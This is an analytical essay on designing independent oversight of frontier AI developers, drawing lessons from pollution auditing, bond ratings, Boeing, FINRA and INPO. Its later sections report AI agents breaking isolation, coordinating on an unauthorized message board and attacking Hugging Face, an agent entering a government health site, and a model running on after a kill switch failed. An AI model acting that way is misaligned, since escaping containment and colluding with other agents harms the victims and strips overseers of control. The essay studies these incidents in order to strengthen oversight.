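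Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately on the plants they were assigned under the new one. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

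The White House Accord resembles Gujarat's old system, since each developer hires and pays its own auditor. It is weaker in one way, because Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because plants feared how the regulator would respond. Assigning auditors to developers would not create the same fear if the auditors reported only to the developers' boards.

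The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat checks. Repeat checks would be harder in AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas a model's behavior varies from run to run. If one team saw a model escape from its test environment in two of 100 runs and another saw six, the gap could easily be chance. If they saw 20 and 60 escapes in 1,000 runs each, the model or the tests would almost certainly have differed. The developer would also have to keep the exact version of the model available, and the second team would have to use the same software as the first.

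Few organizations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment might mean a draw among three or four of them. Some would have to drop out because they had advised the developer or hired its staff. An official could still choose at random from the rest, and the developer could no longer replace an auditor who found too many problems.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made the change. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing, comparing the two agencies' ratings of about 800 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

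Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterward its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, because it could expect larger fees or the bond was of lower quality. Since Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the change.

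The study shows that ratings rose but doesn't show that they became less accurate, because Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. Still, the pattern across bonds is what one would expect if fees influenced the agency's judgment.

An AI auditor could face more pressure to please its clients than a rating agency does. Standard & Poor's had many clients, while an auditor of the Accord's signatories has at most six. If it audited three of them for similar fees, losing one would cost it a third of its income from those audits. AI audits are also harder to check afterward. A bond either pays or defaults, but a dangerous model may cause no visible harm for a long time, so an overly generous auditor might never lose its reputation.

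The finding doesn't apply directly to CAISI or UK AISI, which receive public money. It also doesn't show that investors would be ideal people to pay for AI audits. An investor who pays for an audit can't easily stop others from using the result, and one who already owns shares may not want bad news to spread.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company's own employees do much of a regulator's checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

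The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers certify parts of their own designs. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this program. By late 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft included the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

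Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

Unlike the studies of auditors and bond ratings, this is a single case with no comparison group. FAA engineers might have missed the problem even if they had done all the work themselves. Manufacturers had certified parts of aircraft for decades while flying became much safer, and an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary recommended in 2020 that the FAA keep delegating. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and barred companies from interfering with their work.

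The comparison with AI is closest for the internal teams that the Accord requires, which would also consist of employees judging their employer's product, but no public authority approves them or protects them from their managers. CAISSI is also weaker than the FAA, which had the legal power to refuse certification and long experience with aircraft.

An AI developer can also make a late change like the one to MCAS, by retraining a model or altering its safeguards after evaluators have finished. A favorable result may then apply only to a version that nobody will use. The developer should have to report such changes, and the reviewer should repeat its most important tests on the release version.

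### Which safeguard fits which problem

| How the reviewer loses independence | Safeguard | Evidence | Main difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses its auditor | An official or lottery assigns the auditor | Good, as part of the Gujarat package | Few qualified auditors |
| The developer pays its auditor | Developers pay into a common fund with fixed fees | Good, from Gujarat and bond ratings | A company can leave a voluntary fund |
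| The reviewer relies on the developer's results | A second team repeats a random sample of tests | Good, as part of the Gujarat package | Results vary, and the team needs the same version |
| Evaluators hope for a job with the developer | A cooling-off period before they can take one | Mixed | It may discourage scarce experts |
| Politicians can dismiss the director over a finding | A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct or neglect | Indirect | Presidents may ignore it or courts strike it down |
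| Silence suits the developer or the government | A legal duty to publish by a fixed date | Limited | Officials can still restrict access |

Cooling-off periods are mainly aimed at the influence of future jobs, but studies differ on whether that influence makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who later moved to private careers were generally tougher, perhaps because a strong record impressed employers. A lawyer who wins cases is useful to a law firm's clients, whereas a patent examiner has less to gain from being strict. An AI evaluator could be in either position.

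A one-year ban on joining any developer whose model an evaluator had tested would be a reasonable compromise, if the government paid part of the evaluator's salary during that year. Without pay, the ban might make government work unattractive to the people CAISSI most needs. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that government ethics offices lack the knowledge to judge conflicts of interest in AI, so they would need training to enforce the ban well.

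Fixed terms are meant to limit political control, and there is some indirect evidence for them from central banks. Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, although countries that disliked inflation may have chosen both independent banks and low inflation. A fixed term might have protected Burns, but it would not have stopped the White House from choosing a more obedient director.

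American law also limits this safeguard. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president. CAISSI's director has far less power, so Congress may have more freedom, but a president could still challenge the protection. Congress could instead require the president to give it notice and reasons before dismissing the director, as the law already does for inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse within agencies. However, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without the required notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

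A duty to publish has similar limits. The law requires the Pentagon's independent weapons tester to put its annual reports online, but in 2026 the office removed the public copies and began requiring a Defense Department access card to read them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses from the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by 74% and its budget by nearly 80%.

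A publication rule for CAISSI would therefore need someone able to enforce it. Congress could set a date for each report, require the center to send the full version to the relevant committees at the same time, and let outsiders sue if the public version didn't appear. Officials could still classify details of an attack, but they would find it harder to hide a test or a bad result, because members of both parties would already have the report.

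## Which kind of body should do the technical review?

As long as there are only about five frontier developers, a government agency is probably best placed to run the most sensitive tests of their models. Private auditors could examine the rest of each company's safety work, provided the company doesn't choose them. The main American proposals rely more on private review. A bill in the House of Representatives would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body with no government oversight.

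The table gives the usual form of each design, although real proposals often mix them.

| Design | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, unless a law requires access | The agency, if its superiors allow it | A regulator or court, if a law provides for it |
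| Independent verification organization | The developer, from a list of licensed bodies | Usually the developer | The developer, under a legal duty | The developer or the verifier, depending on the law | Public prosecutors; the government can also withdraw the verifier's license |
| Supervised self-regulatory organization | Its board, under a public supervisor | Member companies | Members, as a condition of membership | The organization | The organization, with an appeal to the supervisor |
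| Embedded evaluator | The developer, by contract | The developer or a donor | The developer | The evaluator, as far as the contract allows | Nobody |

### Government agencies, with and without a veto

OpenAI proposed mandatory reviews with no power to block a launch. Eight days later, in June 2026, Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse a release. Khan likens this approach to the FAA's.

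Khan thinks OpenAI's approach could work for most risks, because the developer would have to publish the findings and could still be liable for severe harm. The approach is weakest against a catastrophe, which a later court judgment could not undo. Letting officials veto a model would address that weakness, but wrongly blocking a safe model could cost its developer months of revenue. Developers would therefore have more to gain from influencing those officials.

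Even an agency with strong legal powers may depend on industry for its methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, using some data from the developers. Khan argues that whoever defines this measure effectively decides what counts as dangerous. She would accept the industry's help if CAISI published its methods, had outsiders validate them and kept final control over their content.

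Australia plans to combine enforcement with technical expertise, which American law mostly keeps separate. On November 10, its government announced mandatory safety and security standards for frontier developers and released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. A new regulator would enforce the standards, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the expertise. Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet published draft legislation, a start date or the thresholds for deciding which companies are covered.

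### Private verifiers with a government license

An independent verification organization is a private body that a government approves to assess developers' safety practices. Staff at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, say they developed it a decade ago. One of them writes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the model is spreading through state bills, studies and pilots "from California to Connecticut".

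Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the idea to Congress in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026. The draft would make CAISI permanent and have it license the verifiers. Developers would face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which quotes a critic who calls the auditing regime "aggressive".

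On July 23 the two sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It places duties on three groups of developers:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new or substantially modified model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, no later than its release.
- Large developers would also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it.
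- Very large developers would also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

The auditor would check whether a company follows its framework. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the verifier assesses whether the framework would reduce catastrophic risk adequately if the company followed it. Suppose a framework requires engineers to run agents behind a particular network filter. A company could easily pass the audit because its engineers use the filter, yet fail the verification because the filter couldn't contain a model that is good at finding software flaws.

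Neither the auditor nor the verifier could fine anyone. The attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would also let the Commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *HR9925*, from the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. That power would give the government a clearer basis for an emergency order than the export law it used against Claude Fable 5.

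The FRONTIER Act focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill identifies these companies by revenue and spending on AI development. PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold for a very large developer at $5 billion. If that is right, a company below the threshold could produce a dangerous model, since Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion.

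In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

King supports the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change their methods as models change. Fathom expects a competitive market to improve those methods. But competition improves a product when the buyer wants a good one, and a developer may mainly want a quick pass. The market would also be tiny. If five developers shared four verifiers, three would have only one client each and could go out of business if that client left.

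Fathom proposes making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. That would work better for frequent harms than for catastrophes. A verifier that approves a weak framework may see nothing go wrong for years, and after a disaster it probably could not pay for the damage. Withdrawing a verifier's license for careless work before any harm occurs would be more useful, but it requires officials who understand the work well enough to recognize carelessness.

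### The state bills

An early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. That protection would have given companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but if the certifier was lax, people harmed by a model would have found it harder to win compensation.

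AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This is a modest step, since enrollment doesn't show that an auditor is competent, but it would at least let a developer's customers find out who did an audit and whether anyone had complained about the auditor.

Neither bill became law in 2025. Both could carry over into 2026, but the legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, so any bill not passed by then would have to start again in a new session.

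Illinois's SB 315 matters partly because OpenAI wants Congress to build on it in federal law, together with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's federal version would make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, which SB 53 does not require. Khan points out that such an auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. She suggests giving a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy.

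OpenAI also wants the federal law to displace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns against displacing them before the federal system is ready. Congress could cancel the state rules in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors, and developers might face no working system in the meantime.

### What auditors would examine

Bills like these depend on auditors having enough access to reach a sound conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for that access. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require access to non-public information.

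The audit would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior by the model; theft of models or data; and broader social harms, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because a model that passes every test might still be dangerous if the company ran it on badly secured computers, or if managers could overrule the safety team without recording why. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally, which many tests before release would miss.

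Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What it would need | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold, relying heavily on the company's information | The best access that outside assessors get today | Possible now; recommended for frontier AI generally |
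| AAL-2 | Whether risks across the company are under control, with less reliance on its statements | More internal records and a wider review of the organization | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | As for AAL-2, with fewer assumptions and fuller coverage | New auditing methods, tested in pilots | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Methods that work even if the company is trying to mislead | Not yet feasible |

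Suppose a developer claims that its agents cannot reach the internet during training. At the first level, an auditor might read the network settings the developer provides and try to break out of a test copy. At the second, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare network records with the developer's list of incidents. To rule out deception, the auditor would need evidence that the records were complete and that the developer was not training another model elsewhere. A full account of how the developer had used its computing power would help, but nobody can yet verify such an account reliably.

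An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and withdraw the conclusion automatically if any condition stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

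The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. This would address a gap in the White House Accord. Signatories are due to hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters, but there is no public rule on who qualifies or what level of assurance the audit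 should reach.

Some of the people behind the plan could gain from it, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which assess products or AI models, and of a company that insures AI risks. Not every coauthor endorses every claim. Still, the plan acknowledges that the two highest levels are out of reach for now and that companies could turn auditing into a box-checking exercise, limits that someone promoting it for profit would probably leave out.

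### The developers' own standards body

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would share models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). Hassabis wanted it to start work before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

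Besides testing, the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Competitors would then be agreeing to delay their products, which raises the same antitrust problem as any pacing agreement. Government supervision could help with this. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions the exchange fixed for its members, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI body without a public supervisor could not use that argument.

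The companies have since moved toward a body without one. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed people told The Information that the companies would tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). As of early December, it does not appear to have started.

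Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected publicly. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes a report by The Information and appeared on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

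The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its founders had not settled whether it would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to supplement CAISI's work with additional tests. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, nobody has said what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

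The first round of assessments would leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, although the body's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this will let three companies write entry requirements for their competitors. It could also leave a large gap in coverage at the start, since a company that dislikes the rules doesn't have to join.

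Nguyen and colleagues raise five problems that any such body must solve: its independence, the handling of national security secrets, its legitimacy abroad and with the public, its access to models and talent, and the weak science of measurement. They think a FINRA-style body could still work if its designers separated three jobs. People without industry funding would define "safe". Developers would pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the tests, such as a partnership between RAND, which has long experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit.

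This division addresses a weakness that a balanced board cannot fix. FINRA's public directors outnumber its industry directors, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a concern about "composition drift", in which the public directors' own interests change over time. If developers paid only for tools, even a board sympathetic to them would have less opportunity to soften the standard. But tools also affect results, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the same puzzles showed, so the independent evaluators would need the right to modify the tools developers paid for.

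Nguyen and colleagues also recommend that a developer sign a single commitment to provide both money and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. The developer then could not quietly withdraw one after a bad result. This may be their most practical recommendation, because the three companies could adopt it without a new law.

### Lessons from FINRA and INPO

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors trading and resolves disputes, and its members' fees fund it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It can fine or expel firms. These powers have force because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong, so an expelled firm can't simply carry on without FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

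FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows what can happen when the public supervisor pays too little attention. In the early 1990s it ran and regulated the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no quotes in odd eighths for 70 of them. If dealers use only even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices is at least 25 cents instead of 12.5, and investors pay the difference.

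The association had not stopped this, although it had better data than the two professors. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to police its members, and the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on oversight over five years. It also separated its regulatory work from the running of the market. This correction was possible because outsiders could examine the prices and a public agency could punish the regulator. The developers' planned body has no such agency above it, and outsiders cannot see most of what happens during AI testing.

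A supervised AI body might also have to wait for its supervisor before using its strongest penalty. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own. Legislators who want an AI body to keep a developer's model off the market will therefore probably need a public agency that can review its decisions quickly.

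The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a better reputation. American power companies founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a good rating can lower a company's insurance premiums. INPO can't fine a plant or shut it down.

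In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the sociologist Joseph Rees explains why the companies took INPO seriously. Each knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and they also feared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticized management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a harsh letter, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have worked best once the government had acted.

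Like nuclear operators, AI developers have some common interest, since an attack by one company's agents can bring new rules for all of them. But most American nuclear operators had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they lost little by helping one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who joined an inspection could learn how a model was trained as well as how it was secured. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that competing developers test one another's models. For the same reason, this would work better for finished models than for training systems.

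INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential. That probably makes staff more candid, but the public can't judge whether the inspectors are strict. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, after years of visits by both INPO and the NRC. Confidential peer review therefore works better alongside a public regulator than in place of one.

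### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could see problems that no pre-release test would reveal. Fladgate describes a September 20 incident in which an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. An embedded evaluator who could read the system's records might have learned of the failure the same day.

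Evaluators stationed at a developer may hesitate to embarrass staff whose building they share and whose help they need every day. Bank supervisors know this risk well. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has stationed staff at the largest banks for years, and a 2009 review it commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators between developers would reduce this risk, although each newcomer would need weeks to learn a different company's systems.

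METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best public example of what private reviewers can do with good access. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and METR published its report on August 26, so METR had at most 37 days to investigate and write it. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

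Counting those messages and studying the agents' reasoning required OpenAI's internal records. With them, METR could tell the public something that Hugging Face, the victim, could not have learned from its own servers. OpenAI and Redwood Research, another outside group, each published a report the same day, so readers could compare three accounts.

METR called its investigation "brief" in the title. It covered one attack, although OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. METR investigated after the event and with OpenAI's consent. It had no power to demand further records or order changes, and a company could refuse a similar request next time. The case is good evidence that a skilled private team can explain an incident within weeks, but not of how often companies would invite such a team while an incident was still secret.

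So few people are qualified that even a respected reviewer would find it difficult to be independent. According to 李, the founders of the developers' standards body had considered Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers, but had not yet approached everyone on their list. If Barnes accepted, METR might investigate companies that funded the body she advised.

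### A government tester or a market of auditors?

Khan makes the best case for government testing. She compares the proposed market of AI auditors with FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because there are too many services for officials to assess themselves. There are only roughly five frontier developers, so the government doesn't have that problem with AI. It could build one team faster than it could build an industry of certified assessors, and that team could work with classified information without taking money from the companies it tests.

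The cost of building tests supports the same conclusion. If four private verifiers each spent the $24.6 million a year that IFP proposes for CAISI to develop evaluations and standards, the total would be $98.4 million, most of it for similar work. If they shared one set of tests instead, they would compete mainly on price, speed and how demanding they were.

The number of developers could also grow a lot before a public team became impractical. In the earlier example, eight evaluators could review 30 models a year. If 20 developers released models at the same rate, the government would need 32 evaluators to review 120 models a year. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, those evaluators would cost $11.2 million a year. UK AISI already has more than three times as many technical staff.

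But those evaluators would only test models. Checking how a company secures its computers, handles warnings and makes decisions takes more people, and much of the work resembles ordinary corporate auditing. Private firms could do this part without access to state secrets. Khan also thinks it would be reasonable to mix public and private assessors if companies begin to use many more models internally.

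The main argument against relying on a single public agency comes from 2026, when the White House removed CAISI's director and stopped its publications. No other American body had both the access and the duty to replace those publications. Officials would have found it harder to silence several licensed verifiers. Private verifiers might also pay salaries that the civil service can't.

Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, goes further and prefers auditors that developers choose and the government does not license. A serious concern about licensing is that an official who can withdraw a license can pressure an auditor, for instance to find fault with a company in a dispute with the Pentagon. Licensing can also protect the first licensed firms from newcomers with better methods.

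Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* takes the opposite view, calling for public licensing of frontier developers and the legal authority to stop dangerous work. It argues that the state has to act beforehand because compensation and insurance can't repair a catastrophe. This reasoning supports a public power to stop a model more than it supports having civil servants do every test.

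Londono's approach would let developers pick the most agreeable auditor. The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence against allowing this, because auditors became much more honest once plants stopped choosing and paying them. Londono's worry about political pressure is reasonable, but legislators could address it without letting developers choose their auditors. They could publish the conditions for a license, let an auditor appeal to a court before losing one, and have an independent panel assign auditors by lottery.

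Congress could combine this with the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department's testing center would test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which requires classified knowledge, and licensed auditors would examine the companies. Each auditor would send its full report to the center and the relevant congressional committees on the same day. The center's specialists could then spot careless audits, and Congress would have the auditors' findings even if the White House told the center not to publish.

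## Does independent review give investors confidence?

Investors can learn something from a favorable review only if the reviewer is much more likely to pass a well-run developer than a badly run one. After the United States began inspecting company auditors in 2003, investors responded more strongly to reported earnings, which suggests they can recognize better oversight. There is almost no similar evidence on AI developers yet, because Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 19, 2026, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027.

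### Predictable releases and hidden risks

Investors may want government review to make release dates predictable and to reveal dangers that a developer's own statements leave out. A single review can help with one of these aims and hinder the other.

Release dates matter because a developer must pay for computing power whether or not its next model is on sale. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a short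 delay.

Suppose evaluators find a weakness in a model's containment ten days before launch, and fixing it delays the launch by 30 days. Investors learn something important about the model but can no longer rely on the launch date. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost or postpone about $550 million in sales. Shareholders might still be better off, since an attack by the faulty model could cost the company far more.

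If a reviewer approved every model on the thirtieth day, investors could forecast sales with confidence but would learn nothing about safety. The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 without warning or published reasons, which helped investors neither forecast sales nor learn about safety. With a fixed maximum period for each review, investors would at least know the longest delay to expect.

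Once a developer's shares trade publicly, secret reviews also create an opportunity for insider trading. Evaluators, White House officials and partners who receive a model early may know about a delay before other investors do. Federal officials are barred from trading on such information, but enforcement depends on someone noticing the trades. The government could reduce the risk by promptly announcing that it had extended a review, without describing the weakness it had found.

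### What a pass is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 100 developers undergo review and 20 have inadequate safety controls. A skilled reviewer fails 80% of those 20 and mistakenly fails 10% of the 80 sound developers. A lax reviewer passes 90% of each group, either because it wants to please developers or can't find their faults.

| | Skilled reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
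| Inadequate developers that pass | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound developers that pass | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Total passes | 76 | 90 |
| Chance of inadequate controls after a pass | 4 ÷ 76, or about 5% | 18 ÷ 90, or 20% |
| Chance of inadequate controls after a fail | 16 ÷ 24, or about 67% | 2 ÷ 10, or 20% |

Before any review, an investor who picked a developer at random would have a 20% chance of choosing one with inadequate controls. A pass from the skilled reviewer cuts that chance to about 5%, but the lax reviewer's verdict leaves it at 20%, whether it is a pass or a fail.

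The investor may not know which kind of reviewer issued the pass. If the two kinds seem equally likely, the chance that controls are inadequate despite a pass is about 13%. Doubt about the reviewer therefore removes more than half of the reassurance that a skilled review would have given. Evidence about who pays the reviewer matters to investors for this reason, as it did when bond issuers began paying for their own ratings.

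Pass rates alone would not be enough to identify a lax reviewer of frontier AI. With five developers, the skilled reviewer would pass 3.8 on average and the lax one 4.5, and chance could easily hide that difference. It would be better to have outsiders plant known faults in a test system and publish how many the evaluators found.

Even the skilled reviewer fails eight sound developers, a third of the developers it fails. Their shareholders would lose money from delays that made nobody safer. A quick second test would help, provided that developers couldn't keep retaking it until they passed.

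### Evidence from company accounts

The closest evidence comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspections replaced a system in which auditors reviewed one another's work. The change did not require companies to publish new financial figures, so researchers could study whether investors trusted the existing figures more.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices responded when companies announced their annual earnings. They compared earnings per share with the median forecast by analysts, then measured how far the share price moved, relative to what they would otherwise have expected, over the three days around the announcement. In simplified form:

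price movement = a + b × earnings surprise

The number b is the earnings response coefficient. It should rise if investors consider the earnings figures more credible. The share price then rises more on good news and falls more on bad news, so greater credibility does not necessarily mean a higher share price.

The PCAOB phased in its inspections, which helped the researchers separate their effect from other changes. In 2003 it did limited inspections of the four largest American auditors. From 2004 it did full inspections, every year for auditors with more than 100 listed clients and once every three years for smaller auditors. The researchers compared the large auditors' clients with foreign companies that traded on American exchanges and whose foreign auditors the PCAOB did not inspect at first. For small auditors, they compared clients whose auditors had their first inspection at different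 times.

Gipper and colleagues found that share prices of the large auditors' clients responded almost 20% more strongly to earnings surprises after the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting auditors. A surprise that would have moved a share price by 5% before inspections would move it by nearly 6% afterward. The change became statistically significant after the PCAOB published reports on its first inspections, and it grew after the full inspections. Clients of small auditors showed a similar pattern. Investors also traded more around the release of companies' annual reports.

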